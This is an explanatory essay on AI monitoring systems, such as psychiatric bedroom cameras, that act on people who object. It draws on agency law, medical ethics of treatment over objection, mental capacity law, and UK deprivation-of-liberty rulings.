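# AI systems that act on people who object, in care, policing, schools and prisons

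## Who does the AI system serve, and who is it acting on?

Hospitals, police forces, schools and prisons use AI systems to watch, identify, restrict and sometimes penalise people. Most of these people did not ask for the system and cannot control it, and some object. How much their objections should count is a question for medical ethics and law, and more recently for designers of AI systems.

Oxevision, for example, monitors psychiatric patients in their bedrooms, using an infrared camera and software that tracks movement and can measure pulse and breathing rate. Half of England's mental health trusts (the public bodies that run psychiatric hospitals) have used it, according to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*. A patient on a ward in Essex, whom the published accounts call Miss B, asked staff to turn hers off, but they left it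 on. In April 2026 the ombudsman for health complaints partly upheld her case and found that the monitoring had "exacerbated her feelings of anxiety, vulnerability and fear", as Williamson reported in *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* (2026).

In Miss B's case, LIO Health (formerly Oxehealth) developed the system, Oxevision. Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust deployed it, which involved buying it and deciding which rooms it would be used in and under what rules. Ward staff were its users. These three are the system's principals, the parties whose instructions it is meant to follow. Oxevision doesn't take instructions in words, so they instruct it by choosing its settings and turning it on or off. Miss B was the affected person, because the system acted on her and she was not one of its principals.

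Miss B is not a principal even if the camera was there for her benefit, as LIO Health would say it was. The company describes patient safety as its absolute priority, and by its count the system has flagged 935 ligature incidents on the Essex trust's wards. But it is possible to act for someone's good, as somebody else judges it, while ignoring everything they say. A parent who fits a stair gate, for example, serves the toddler without taking the toddler's orders.

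So the system did not have to obey her "no", and it's hard to see how a general rule could require it to. If everyone a system acted on could command it, a shoplifter could order the shop's cameras to stop recording. The permission to act comes from law or from an institution, and the affected person is not part of that chain of authority. But her objection still counted. Staff had to decide what to do about her request, and the ombudsman faulted their decision.

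### What agency law adds

The common law of agency has rules for three parties: an agent, the principal on whose behalf and under whose control the agent acts, and the third party whom the agent deals with. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, argue that computer science has mostly left out the third party and modelled only the agent and the programmer or user who gives it an objective. In the standard textbook picture, an agent maps what it perceives to what it does, and a rational agent picks the action that it expects to score best on its performance measure. Everybody else is part of the environment. An objection is therefore one more observation, and it changes the action only if somebody built the performance measure so that it would.

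Legal writing on AI can be narrow in the same way. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law and the economics of delegation to examine what can go wrong between principal and agent. The agent may know more than the principal, exceed its authority, act disloyally or hand the job to someone else. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, criticize this approach for leaving out the law's concern for third parties.

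Riedl and Desai's own examples come from shopping. A seller dealing with an agent wants to know whether there is a buyer behind it who can pay. If the agent discloses the buyer, the contract binds seller and buyer. If the agent conceals the buyer, the seller may treat the agent as the buyer and sue it for payment. An agent that exceeds its authority is liable for the seller's resulting loss. Riedl and Desai argue that without these rules, sellers would stop dealing with agents at all. They want developers to train AI agents to disclose, as part of honesty, and to be loyal to the principal. They don't propose applying the rules directly to software, because no court can fine or imprison it.

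Some of this also applies on the ward. A patient can reasonably ask whose system is filming her, who authorised it, and whether it is staying within that authorisation. The ombudsman also found against the Essex trust on two points that are roughly failures of disclosure. The trust gave Miss B too little information and kept too few records of how it used the system in her care.

Unlike Miss B, a seller can walk away. A restaurant that dislikes reservation bots can refuse their bookings, so disclosure gives it information it can act on. Miss B would still have been in the room with Oxevision however much she learned about it. Agency law does cover some people who never agreed to deal with anyone, but it offers them compensation for a wrong. For example, an employer pays when its delivery driver runs over a pedestrian. Where the law has authorised a search or a restraint, there may be no wrong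 to compensate. Riedl and Desai would like to see more loyalty, but a perfectly loyal monitor serves the trust rather than the affected person, doing what the trust wants within the limits of the law.

### Who is objecting

Medicine and the law on mental incapacity have more experience with people who can't leave, and their vocabulary is worth having straight.

Consent is free and informed agreement by a person able to understand and decide the matter. That standard is hard to meet on a locked ward. One London trust's 2025 review found little evidence that its patients' consent to Oxevision had met it, according to the *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026). The summary comes from the Lampard Inquiry, the public inquiry into deaths of mental health patients in Essex.

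Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. *An overview of the Mental Capacity Act 2005*, from the legal publisher LAG, sets out the test in England and Wales under four headings: whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. Under the Act, everyone has capacity until somebody establishes otherwise. An unwise decision is not enough to establish this, so a patient's refusal of a camera that might save her life does not by itself show that she lacks the capacity to decide about it.

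Assent is agreement by someone, such as a child, who cannot give legally valid consent. Under the US federal rules on research with children (eCFR, *§ 46.402 Definitions*), assent must be affirmative, so a child who merely fails to object has not assented. The rules call the parents' agreement "permission".

A surrogate decides for a person without capacity. The patient may have chosen the surrogate in advance, or a court may have appointed one. If neither kind of surrogate is available, Utah law lets a default surrogate make the health care decision (Justia, *Default surrogate*, 2025).

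A guardian is a court-appointed surrogate. The American research rules use the word more loosely, for anyone whom state or local law allows to consent to a child's general medical care. A guardian can authorise an action that the other person refuses, but that person still has not consented to it.

People in quite different positions may ask for an AI system to be turned off. One is a capable adult under legal compulsion, such as a prisoner, someone under arrest, or a detained patient who fully understands what is happening. The institution can't justify overriding her by arguing that she doesn't understand the decision, so it needs another reason, such as a criminal sentence or a danger to other people. Mental health law sometimes also lets clinicians override a capable patient for the patient's own sake, which is harder to defend.

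A person who lacks the capacity to consent can still object, as when a man with advanced dementia keeps pulling at his tracking bracelet. Whoever decides for him must act in his best interests, and must consider his past and present wishes and feelings and whether something less restrictive would work. His pulling may be the best information anyone has about what wearing the bracelet is like for him.

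Children are a third case, and one that changes as they grow up. Parents and schools hold most of the legal authority, but a fifteen-year-old who objects to monitoring software on her laptop may understand the issue as well as they do. A five-year-old probably doesn't, so it would be a mistake to treat their objections alike just because both are minors.

These positions overlap (a detained patient can be sixteen). A patient's incapacity affects who makes the decision, but somebody still has to show that a camera should be on. Oxford Health, a trust that has Oxevision in its seclusion rooms, uses it there without consent only if the patient lacks capacity, the patient is also refusing physical checks or poses a significant risk to others, and the clinical team agrees.

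### What an objection can do

A person's objection can be evidence that the system is mistaken, a reason to act differently, a trigger for a procedure, or a veto.

An objection is stronger evidence that a system is wrong if people are less likely to make it when the system is right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a face-matching alert is as likely to be false as true. Everyone the system has wrongly matched says "that isn't me", but so do 80 in 100 of those it has rightly matched, so the denial raises the probability of error only from 50% to about 56%. If the person instead produces an identity card in another name, which 90 in 100 of the wrongly matched could do and only 5 in 100 of the rightly matched, the probability rises to about 95%. A bare denial is weak evidence, so a lot depends on whether anyone gives the person a chance to support it. Miss B's request was not evidence of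 this sort, and the camera may have been measuring her breathing accurately.

She gave her distress at the monitoring as a reason to act differently, but other reasons can outweigh it. The Lampard Inquiry records that when North East London's mental health trust first wrote rules for Oxevision, a team was to discuss any request to turn it off and follow the patient's wishes "if clinically safe to do so". The weakness of this arrangement is that the people weighing the objection belong to the institution that wanted the camera. The patient may be unable to tell whether staff weighed and rejected the objection or ignored it.

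An objection that acts as a trigger changes who decides, or when. In New York, under Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2994-C*, a patient whom clinicians have found to lack capacity may object to that finding, to the choice of surrogate or to the surrogate's decision. The objection prevails unless a court has found that the patient lacks capacity or there is another legal basis for overriding it. According to the longer text on FindLaw, if the patient objects to treatment, the court must also make any other finding the law requires. Under Utah's statute, on Justia, a patient can object to a finding of incapacity in speech, in writing or by any other act that clearly indicates the objection. Staff must then treat the patient as having capacity unless, for example, the patient withdraws the objection or a court rules against it.

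At East London's trust, staff record a patient's concern about Oxevision and take it to a team discussion. The camera can stay on in the meantime, and no patient can opt out unless the clinicians agree. This procedure is much weaker than New York's, where a patient's objection stands until someone outside the hospital overrules it.

A veto stops the action. An adult with capacity can veto most treatment in an ordinary hospital, and some people without capacity have something close to a veto over medical research. Under section 33 of the Mental Capacity Act, researchers may not do anything to which such a participant appears to object, "whether by showing signs of resistance or otherwise", and they must withdraw him without delay if he indicates in any way that he wants to leave the project. There are narrow exceptions. Researchers may carry on with something intended to protect him from harm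 or to reduce pain or discomfort, and they may continue treatment he was already getting through the project if stopping it would put his health at significant risk.

If a man who cannot consent pulls his arm away from a needle, that ends a blood sample for a study, but doctors who need a sample to treat him may be allowed to take it after considering his resistance. His understanding is the same in both cases, but the actions are for different people. Research is largely for others, and section 33 obliges researchers to assume that his interests outweigh those of science and society. Treatment is supposed to be for him. An institution that wants to override an objection therefore has a strong incentive to describe its system as protecting the person who objects, and that description deserves checking.

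How much weight a person's objection carries in practice depends a good deal on the setting. In ordinary medicine, a capable adult can veto treatment. Psychiatric detention removes part of that veto, but the objection usually still counts as a reason against treatment, and the patient keeps some procedural protections. Capacity and guardianship law mostly treats resistance as a reason against acting, though at certain points it triggers review by a court or an independent check. On wards with bedroom cameras, practice has varied between trusts. At most, capable patients have a near-veto, where staff must get their agreement before switching the cameras on. Someone whom the police stop after a computer match can mainly offer evidence of error. Pupils and prisoners usually have the least say, with objections that staff may weigh and whatever complaints process exists. With machines that use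 force, an objection can even count against the person, since an operator may take resistance as grounds for more force. People facing automated decisions about benefits or credit often have a right to ask for human review. For general-purpose AI models, which take their instructions in words, developers' rules can make harm to an outsider a reason against acting, but they don't let the outsider instruct the model.

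## When may clinicians treat a patient who objects?

In ordinary medicine, a capable adult may refuse treatment, even if she will die as a result. Wright (2022), in *Resuscitating Consent*, quotes the classic American statement of this rule, in which a New York court held in 1914 that any adult of sound mind may decide "what shall be done with his own body". Doctors may offer alternatives and try to persuade her, but they may not force her, according to Vermont Ethics Network's *Right to Refuse Medical Treatment*.

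Whether clinicians may treat a patient who objects depends heavily on whether she is of "sound mind". American hospitals usually apply a test much like the English one, but also require the patient to appreciate how the information applies to her. Many clinicians also use a sliding scale and expect the patient to do better on the test when the decision is riskier, so they examine a refusal most closely when it would kill her.

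Fischkoff, Prager and colleagues (2021) write in *Ethical Framework to Guide Decisions of Treatment Over Objection* that, in their experience, clinicians seldom assess a patient of doubtful capacity who goes along with the doctor. An objection therefore often prompts the assessment, which can then allow clinicians to override the objection. Howland and Cinderella (2024) warn in *How to Decide Whether to Treat Over Objection*, a guide for hospital psychiatrists, that treating teams are more likely to question the capacity of patients from minority groups.

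### Why incapacity doesn't settle the matter

When a patient fails the test, someone else has to make the decision, but the patient's objection still counts. Being held down can hurt or frighten him even if he can't compare treatment options.

Navin, Wasserman and Haimann discussed a 63-year-old man with Down syndrome who screamed at the prospect of lung surgery. In their 2019 article, they argue that people without capacity are still persons, and that treating their preferences as "morally irrelevant noise" is disrespectful (quoted in Oakland University, *OU, OUWB professors’ efforts to move the bar on clinical ethics practices*, 2019). Doctors must give those preferences some weight, but the argument doesn't settle how much.

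Wright argues that autonomy includes control over one's body as well as the ability to reason about what happens to it, and that a patient who has lost much of that ability can still have a claim to control. She distinguishes treatment without consent from treatment over objection. A doctor who operates on an unconscious accident victim acts without consent, but nobody has to overpower or deceive the patient. Treatment over objection means treating a patient who has refused, which may take force or deception. Wright wants states to give every adult an absolute legal capacity to refuse, which only a court could override, and she accepts that some patients would lose their health or their lives as a result.

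Unless a court has appointed a guardian with power to consent, Vermont law lets clinicians treat an adult who lacks capacity and objects, in words or otherwise, in only two circumstances. The first is when his advance directive (instructions written while he could still decide) includes a clause that lets his chosen agent override his later refusals. The second is when he faces death or serious, irreversible injury unless he gets treatment within 24 hours. This emergency power lapses once he is stable, and staff must then stop if he still refuses.

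Never forcing treatment would be strange, though. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *When a Patient Refuses Treatment, What Should Doctors Do?* describes a psychotic patient who has a life-threatening infection and refuses antibiotics for irrational reasons. The drugs would save him at little risk. Kenneth Prager, a physician and ethicist at Columbia, thinks doctors should treat him, and that seems right.

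### Rubin and Prager's seven questions

Most cases are less clear than that one. In 2018 Jonah Rubin and Prager published seven questions for deciding such cases. Prager had developed the questions from notes on thousands of ethics consultations over 25 years. They are for patients who lack capacity and refuse medical, rather than psychiatric, treatment.

*Three Kinds of Decision-Making Capacity for Refusing Medical Interventions* (Navin, Brummett and Wasserman, 2021) describes Mrs. P, a 77-year-old woman with dementia and chronic kidney disease. She came to hospital from her nursing home with an acute kidney injury, after refusing food and medicine for five days. With regular dialysis, medication and feeding she would probably live to be discharged. She says she doesn't want to be "tied up here any longer", wants no more procedures or tubes, and just wants to go home.

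Mrs. P's doctors find that she lacks capacity, partly because she can't say what the catheter in her chest is for. Her daughter, who is attentive and well informed, consents to everything they propose. Staff have been sedating and restraining Mrs. P for dialysis, and she has pulled out a nasal feeding tube. Staff now want to put one through her abdominal wall. Rubin and Prager's questions apply to her as follows.

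1. How severe is the harm likely to be without treatment? She would probably die.

2. How imminent is that harm? She probably has days or weeks. That is soon, but it may leave time to talk to her again, and it might not meet Vermont's 24-hour test.

3. How well would the treatment work? It would probably get her out of hospital, but it wouldn't cure her dementia. If waste products in her blood are adding to her confusion, a few sessions of dialysis might clear her head enough for her to decide for herself. Howland and Cinderella think that doctors can sometimes justify a limited number of forced treatments for this purpose.

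4. What are the risks of the treatment? Dialysis is routine, but hers comes with repeated sedation, which is more dangerous for a frail woman who has recently had pneumonia.

5. How is being forced likely to affect her emotionally? Badly, on the evidence so far. Being tied up is the first thing she complains about, and with her dementia she may face each session not knowing why people are restraining her.

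6. Why is she refusing, and can anyone address the reason? She objects to restraint, to tubes and to being away from home. Staff can't simply remove the restraints, since they use them because she resists. But they could find out whether she would accept a short course of treatment, or treatment somewhere more familiar.

7. What are the logistics of treating her over her objection? They are poor. Prager says that doctors cannot force dialysis on a resisting patient three times a week, even if she will die without it. The new feeding tube would take only one procedure, but she removed the last tube herself.

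Based on these answers, a few sessions of dialysis look easier to defend than an open-ended course. Another team might disagree, because the questions have no weights or scoring rule. Rubin accepts this, and gives his own example of a man blinded by cataracts who wants to see again but refuses the operation. Many doctors would operate, given the low risk and high success rate. Others would hold back because surgery would reverse an existing harm rather than prevent a new one.

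Two cases from Howland and Cinderella show which answers can change a decision. In each, an older man refuses to let surgeons amputate his leg below the knee. The operation, its risks and the sedation required are the same for both. One man has dementia and diabetic ulcers that will eventually require the surgery, but he has no acute infection. He thinks the surgeons may inject poison into his wounds. This is a delusion, but his wife reports that he used to say he wanted to "die whole". The other man is delirious from a severe bone infection that may kill him, and the only reason he gives for refusing is "the dog". His wife says he had wanted life-saving treatment if he had a good chance of recovery. Howland and Cinderella would not operate on the first man. They would operate on the second because his surgery is urgent, fits what he used to want, and would probably treat the cause of his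 incapacity.

The seven questions don't include whether a surrogate agrees. Mrs. P's daughter can say what her mother valued and can comfort her through a procedure, and the daughter's consent may also be legally necessary. But as Fischkoff and colleagues point out, a patient who has lost capacity still keeps some of the claims she had, so the daughter's consent doesn't cancel her mother's objection.

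### What the consultants at one hospital recommended

Fischkoff and colleagues reviewed every ethics consultation at Columbia's 745-bed hospital between April 2017 and May 2020 about whether to treat a patient who lacked capacity and objected. The 35 patients had a median age of 55. Four in five lacked capacity because of a psychiatric condition, and the rest because of a medical one such as dementia. Some patients had refused more than one treatment, so the consultants made 41 decisions. They recommended treating the patient despite the objection in 26 (63%) and recommended against it in 15.

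The researchers took the consultants' answers to six of the questions from the notes and tested each question separately to see which answers went with a recommendation to proceed. They report the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds in one group of cases with the odds in another. For example, if consultants recommend treatment in 12 cases and advise against it in 2, the odds of proceeding are 6 to 1. The counts below were calculated from the paper's totals and odds ratios.

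| Consultants' assessment | Recommended going ahead | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm not imminent | 14 of 27 | comparison group |
| Harm imminent | 12 of 14 | 5.57 (1.04 to 29.79) |
| Low logistical barriers | 11 of 12 | comparison group |
| Medium logistical barriers | 14 of 19 | 0.25 (0.03 to 2.51) |
| High logistical barriers | 1 of 10 | 0.01 (0.0006 to 0.19) |
| High distress expected from coercion | 8 of 18 | comparison group |
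| Medium distress expected | 14 of 19 | 3.50 (0.88 to 13.93) |
| Low distress expected | 4 of 4 | no usable estimate |

Logistics had by far the strongest association with whether the consultants recommended treating a patient who objected. When forcing the patient would have been very difficult, they recommended it once in ten decisions. One patient had a large brain tumour that doctors thought would soon push his brain out of place. Radiation was in his best medical interests, but he was not a candidate for it because he had a history of psychosis and violence, and repeatedly sedating him for the sessions would have been difficult and dangerous.

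Imminent harm raised the odds of proceeding, though the confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a thirtyfold increase. The harm's severity and the treatment's risks and likely efficacy had no significant effect. Fischkoff and colleagues suspect this is partly because doctors rarely propose a treatment with a poor balance of risk and benefit.

The expected distress of coercion also had no significant effect, and Fischkoff and colleagues conclude that it had little influence. The counts make that doubtful. Consultants recommended going ahead in 44% of the decisions where they expected high distress, 74% where they expected medium distress, and all four where they expected low distress. A simple test for a trend across the three levels, which is not in the paper, gives a p-value of about 0.02. This evidence is also weak, because distress probably goes along with difficult logistics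 and the researchers did not separate the two. Still, the study does not show that these consultants ignored how patients would feel.

The study provides no findings on the patients' reasons for refusing, because the researchers left that question out of the analysis when the answers proved too varied to quantify. They nevertheless list it in their discussion among the questions with very little statistical impact.

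All of this comes from 41 decisions at a single hospital. Prager, who helped devise the questions, worked there with the consultants who used them. Doctors chose which cases to refer, and Fischkoff and colleagues think they mostly referred patients with strong reasons for treatment, which would raise the 63%. The study could examine only what the consultants recommended, because there is no agreed standard for judging whether they were right.

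### If forcing becomes easy

None of the 41 Columbia decisions involved a machine, so we can only infer what the results mean for machines. If clinicians held back mainly because forcing a patient is difficult, they would hold back less when a machine makes it easy. Mrs. P can pull out a feeding tube, but a camera in her bedroom needs no sedation or restraints and keeps recording however much she resists.

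Sedation is a rough comparison, since it can remove a patient's ability to resist. Two nurses at one Tanzanian hospital each described such a case to the interviewers for *Responding to Moral Challenges in Clinical Practice*. In one, a Jehovah's Witness and his family had refused a blood transfusion, and staff gave him one under anaesthetic without his consent or his family's knowledge. In the other, a woman refused a necessary operation because she believed it would stop her having more children, and staff sedated her and operated. The nurses mention consulting managers in one case and legal staff in the other, but don't mention either patient lacking capacity. Two anecdotes can't establish how often this happens, but they do show that consulting colleagues is no substitute for the patient's ability to resist.

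Dialysis is logistically difficult when a patient objects, partly because repeated sedation and restraint are terrible for her. If a machine spares her that, the case for going ahead seems stronger. The rest of the difficulty falls on the staff, who have to find enough people to hold her down, for example. That trouble doesn't harm the patient, but it gives staff a reason to ask whether the treatment is worth it. A hospital that automates this work would have to ask that question deliberately, and give more weight to the patient's distress and her reason for refusing.

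### Refusing without the usual capacity

Navin, Brummett and Wasserman go further than asking doctors to give weight to preferences like Mrs. P's. They think she may have the capacity to refuse after all. The usual test requires her to understand and compare all her options, including no treatment. But people often reject a whole set of options without comparing them. For example, someone who can't bear the thought of moving house can decide to stay without viewing the properties for sale.

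Navin and colleagues describe two kinds of refusal that work this way. In a burdens-based refusal, every treatment on offer involves something the patient will not accept for any benefit, such as more tubes. In a goals-based refusal, every treatment conflicts with a goal she puts above everything else, such as going home or letting her disease take its course. She needs to understand enough to see the conflict and have a general grasp of how serious the consequences could be, but she doesn't need to know how one feeding tube differs from another.

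Doctors would have to check that she gives the same reason consistently, that no one is pressuring her, and that the refusal doesn't come from a delusion or mental illness. They would also need evidence that her objection overrides everything else. This could come from her own explanation now or, if she can't give one, from what she said in the past or how she has lived. Navin and colleagues argue that a refusal that passes these checks should have the same authority as any capable adult's, even if it leads to her death. The seven questions would then no longer apply, since Rubin and Prager wrote them for patients who lack capacity.

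This account reverses the sliding scale, under which Mrs. P must meet an especially high standard because she may die. It also depends on difficult judgments. "I just want to go home" could express a settled goal or a frightened person's feelings on a bad afternoon. And a doctor who doubts that Mrs. P grasps the danger can still find that she lacks the general understanding that even this test requires. Still, the account is right that if she objects to being tied down, her ignorance about the catheter doesn't make her objection any less informed. The same could be true of a psychiatric patient who refuses to have a camera in her bedroom on any terms and doesn't know how it measures her pulse, although the exclusion for mental illness would let her doctors argue otherwise.

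### Children who say no

A child's refusal usually has less legal force than an adult's, even when the child reasons well. In most US states, people under 18 can't legally consent to medical care, so most non-emergency treatment requires the consent of a parent or guardian (Pope, 2025, *Consent and Surrogate Decision Making*). Navin and colleagues mention exceptions for emancipated minors, mature minors and certain kinds of care that young people can consent to by statute.

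According to Navin and colleagues' summary of its 2016 position, the American Academy of Pediatrics accepts that older children are often capable of informed consent, but holds that parents usually have the right and the responsibility to choose. It also says that doctors and parents have a moral duty to include the child's voice in the decision. One way to do that is to ask honestly for the child's assent. A doctor who will give an injection whatever the child says shouldn't ask as though the child's answer will decide it.

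The usual reason for giving a capable fourteen-year-old less say than a capable adult is that adults owe her an open future, so her present preferences shouldn't close off too much of her later life. Navin and colleagues accept this, and they count a capable child's refusal as a serious moral claim that other considerations can override. They also doubt that many young children can make a burdens-based refusal. A child who hates needles may reject every vaccine, but she probably doesn't understand what diseases she is risking and so can't have weighed them against her dislike of needles.

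US federal rules generally require a child's assent to take part in research, and silence doesn't count as assent. Ordinary treatment has no such general requirement, and clinicians can easily mistake a child's silence for willingness. An ethics board can waive assent to research in three situations: if the children are too young or too unwell to consult, if the study offers an important direct benefit to their health that they can't get outside research, or if it meets the conditions for waiving an adult's consent. Under the second exception, parents can enrol a seriously ill child who refuses, because the trial may be her only chance of getting the treatment.

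### Earlier wishes and present ones

Dementia complicates this further, because the patient once had capacity and may have wanted something different then. The orthodox legal approach gives her earlier wishes priority over her present ones. A surrogate should follow her advance directive if there is one, and otherwise work out what she would have chosen. The surrogate should fall back on her best interests only if there is too little evidence to tell.

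The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended that result. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he observed that a person with dementia can be seen as she is now or in the light of her whole life, and that what is best for her now may not make her life better overall. Agnieszka Jaworska, his main opponent here, sets out the argument he later built on this in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*. Some interests are in having good experiences, and these pass with time, so nobody needs to give an adult the dolls she wanted as a child. Others, which Dworkin calls critical interests, are in what a person values actually coming about. A sailor who loves his wooden boat has an interest in its survival, and it makes sense to preserve the boat for his sake even after he dies.

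A woman who dreaded living on with dementia had a critical interest of this kind. Dworkin holds that it remains hers after she has forgotten it, and that it outweighs her present enjoyment of music or the garden. He also argues from autonomy that her earlier choice governs, because she made it when she could still run her life by her own convictions, and now she can't.

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts much of this but rejects one premise in each argument. She argues that people with dementia can still form critical interests and can retain the capacity for autonomy. Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines two abilities, valuing something and organising one's life around it. Alzheimer's disease can destroy the second while leaving the first. A woman in the middle stages may be too forgetful to plan a visit to her daughter but still care deeply about her. Jaworska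 holds that this caring is enough to give the woman's present interests authority, and that the surrogate's job is to help her act on them.

Other critics give weight to present wishes for different reasons. Rebecca Dresser argues that a surrogate can only affect the present and the future, so there is no point in serving interests that are over. Dworkin's sailor example is a decent answer to her argument. Seana Shiffrin's objection is harder for Dworkin to answer. She thinks controlling one's own experience by making choices is an important part of autonomy, and people can do this long after they have lost any settled values. A defender of Dworkin can agree that this control matters but still insist that a choice expressing someone's values matters more.

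Philosophers mostly discuss a patient who once asked not to be kept alive and now seems content. Often, though, a patient who objects to care once agreed to it. Suppose the man with dementia who keeps pulling at his tracking bracelet agreed in writing to wear it while he was well. Dworkin's argument favours leaving it on if the man has lost the capacity for autonomy and the agreement expressed something he deeply valued, such as sparing his wife worry. Vermont's advance clause for overriding later refusals rests on much the same idea. For Jaworska, it would matter whether he is pulling at the bracelet because he still values walking alone. On Shiffrin's view, his objection would carry weight even if he just wanted the bracelet off.

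Jaworska seems right that people can lose the ability to plan without losing their values, and a surrogate who ignores the difference will discard wishes that deserve respect. Her test gets hard to use as the disease advances. If a man pulls at his bracelet and can no longer explain why, he may be defending his independence or scratching an itch, and nobody watching can be sure which. His written agreement is useful evidence about the first possibility, but he wrote it without ever having worn the bracelet for a week.

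In practice, there is often no record of what the patient wanted earlier. Dresser (2004), in *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*, pointed out that few patients have advance directives, and that most of those directives only name a decision-maker or give very general instructions. Clinicians also tend to favour what patients want now, according to *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, which defends the clinicians against the prevailing view among philosophers. So for most people with dementia, whoever decides about the bracelet will have little to go on except what relatives remember and how the person behaves when someone puts it on them.

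## What does capacity and guardianship law do with an objection?

In England and Wales, a carer who wants to keep a tracking bracelet on a man with dementia must follow the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which mostly applies from the age of 16. She starts by presuming that he can decide for himself. Before concluding that he can't, she must take all practicable steps to help him, such as explaining the bracelet in simple language or with pictures. He may remember the explanation for only a few minutes, but that can be long enough. If he still can't decide, he lacks capacity under the Act only if the cause is an impairment or disturbance of his mind or brain. She can't conclude that he lacks capacity merely from his age or from behaviour that strikes people as odd.

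Next she has to work out what is in his best interests. She must consider his wishes, beliefs and values, and in particular anything relevant that he wrote while he had capacity. She must also consider any less restrictive option and whether he is likely to regain capacity, involve him as far as she reasonably can, and consult the people who care for him and anyone he has named. The Act doesn't rank these factors, so neither his pulling at the bracelet nor his old written agreement to wear it is decisive. If she then reasonably believes that the bracelet is best for him, the law protects her as if he had consented, unless she is negligent.

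A carer may restrain someone only if she also reasonably believes that it is necessary to prevent harm to him, and only if the restraint is proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is. She can't use this power to protect other residents or to save the staff trouble. A carer restrains someone if she uses or threatens force to do something he resists, or restricts his movement, whether or not he resists. The official notes to the Mental Capacity Act 2005 give as examples pulling someone away from a road, putting a seat belt on him, and sedating him for treatment.

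Courts apply these conditions even when the person using force is in a hurry. In one case, police officers laid hands on ZH, an autistic teenager at a swimming pool, before consulting his carers. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Powers of restraint*, the court found that the officers could not reasonably have believed they were acting in his best interests, because they had not consulted the people who knew how force would affect him.

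A locked door counts as restraint because it restricts movement, even if nobody tries to open it. A bedroom camera neither uses force nor restricts movement. If a resident without capacity shouts at her camera every night, the ordinary best-interests test applies, but on the wording of the Act the stricter conditions for restraint do not, at least until staff use what the camera shows to stop her going somewhere. It is odd that her fierce objection doesn't bring in those conditions when a locked door does so without any objection. Privacy law still applies to the camera.

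### What counts as objecting

Schedule 1A of the Mental Capacity Act lists people who can't be deprived of their liberty under that Act, and sets out how to tell whether someone objects. Suppose a hospital wants to detain a patient who lacks capacity so that it can treat her for a mental disorder. If she objects to being a mental health patient, or to any of the treatment, the hospital generally can't rely on the Mental Capacity Act and has to use the Mental Health Act 1983, which has its own criteria for detention and its own tribunal. Her objection doesn't rule out the Mental Capacity Act if an attorney she chose, or a deputy appointed by a court, has validly consented to everything she objects to.

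Under Schedule 1A, whoever decides whether a person objects must consider all the circumstances they can reasonably find out about, including the person's behaviour, wishes, feelings, views, beliefs and values. They must consider past circumstances only so far as it is still appropriate to do so.

A patient can meet this test easily, without speaking, understanding the treatment or having a good reason. Someone who hides in the bathroom whenever the medicine trolley comes round may well be objecting. So may someone who refused psychiatric drugs all her life and is now too ill to show what she wants. An objection changes which statute the hospital must use, and therefore which safeguards the patient gets, but it doesn't mean the patient can go home.

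### The man who never tried to leave

A carer needs more than a reasonable belief to confine someone in a way that amounts to a "deprivation of liberty". She needs a court order or, in a hospital or care home, an authorisation under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards. There is a narrow exception for urgent treatment while a court decides. The Act takes its definition of "deprivation of liberty" from Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires detention to follow a legal procedure and entitles the detained person to a speedy court review.

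England has these safeguards because of a patient who didn't object. In 1997 Bournewood Hospital admitted HL, an autistic man who could not consent, without formally detaining him. He never tried to leave, but *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (Sales and Simler, 2026) recounts that staff kept him sedated and would have detained him at once if he had tried. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held that the hospital had deprived him of his liberty without a proper procedure or any way to get the merits of his confinement reviewed. Parliament then created the safeguards, which provide independent assessors, a representative, an advocate and access to a court.

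In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court considered the cases of three people living outside hospitals and care homes. MIG, a young woman with a learning disability, lived with a foster mother, whom she called "Mummy", and had never tried to leave. Her sister MEG lived in a small NHS home, took tranquillisers for anxiety, and sometimes had outbursts, during which staff restrained her. P, a 38-year-old man with cerebral palsy and Down's syndrome, lived in a staffed bungalow. Carers would have stopped any of them from leaving alone.

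The court held unanimously that P was deprived of his liberty, and by four to three that the sisters were too. Lady Hale, who gave the leading judgment, set what she called an acid test, which asks whether a person is under "continuous supervision and control" and is not free to leave. A person who meets this test is deprived of liberty even if she is comfortable, her carers mean well and she has never objected. Lady Hale's practical reason was that people this vulnerable need somebody independent to check on them from time to time.

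The checking system could not keep up with referrals after the judgment. Sales and Simler give 13,700 referrals for authorisation in the year before it, compared with 332,455 in England alone in 2023–24, by which time there was a backlog of 123,790 cases. In 2017 the Law Commission, the official law reform body, estimated that full compliance would cost £2.2 billion a year. If the acid test was right, everyone in the backlog without an authorisation was being held unlawfully while they waited for the promised independent check.

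### The ruling of June 2026

Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to issue guidance under which some people without capacity could consent to their confinement by showing they were happy with it. The region's attorney general asked the Supreme Court whether this would breach Article 5. On 2 June 2026 seven justices held unanimously that it would not, and overruled *Cheshire West*.

Under the European court's case law, a deprivation of liberty has three elements: a person is confined to a restricted space for more than a negligible time, they have not validly consented, and the state bears some responsibility. Sales and Simler thought the 2014 majority was wrong about the first two.

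To decide whether someone is confined, they replaced the acid test with an assessment of many factors, including the type of restriction, how long it lasts, how staff carry it out and how it affects the person. A normal home and a protective purpose both count against finding a deprivation of liberty. Supervision and not being free to leave are still relevant but aren't enough to establish one. In hard cases, the person's situation should be compared with being held in a prison cell.

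They held that someone can lack the legal capacity to decide where she lives and still give "valid consent" in the Convention's sense. She needs to be conscious of her surroundings, have a basic understanding of her living situation, and be able to express a view about it in some way. This is much less than the informed consent a surgeon needs, and closer to a child's assent. If she shows that she accepts the arrangements, her attitude carries "significant, indeed usually decisive weight", and she will usually fall outside Article 5. If she shows that she doesn't accept them, and the circumstances amount to detention, she will usually count as deprived of her liberty, and her confinement will need authorisation.

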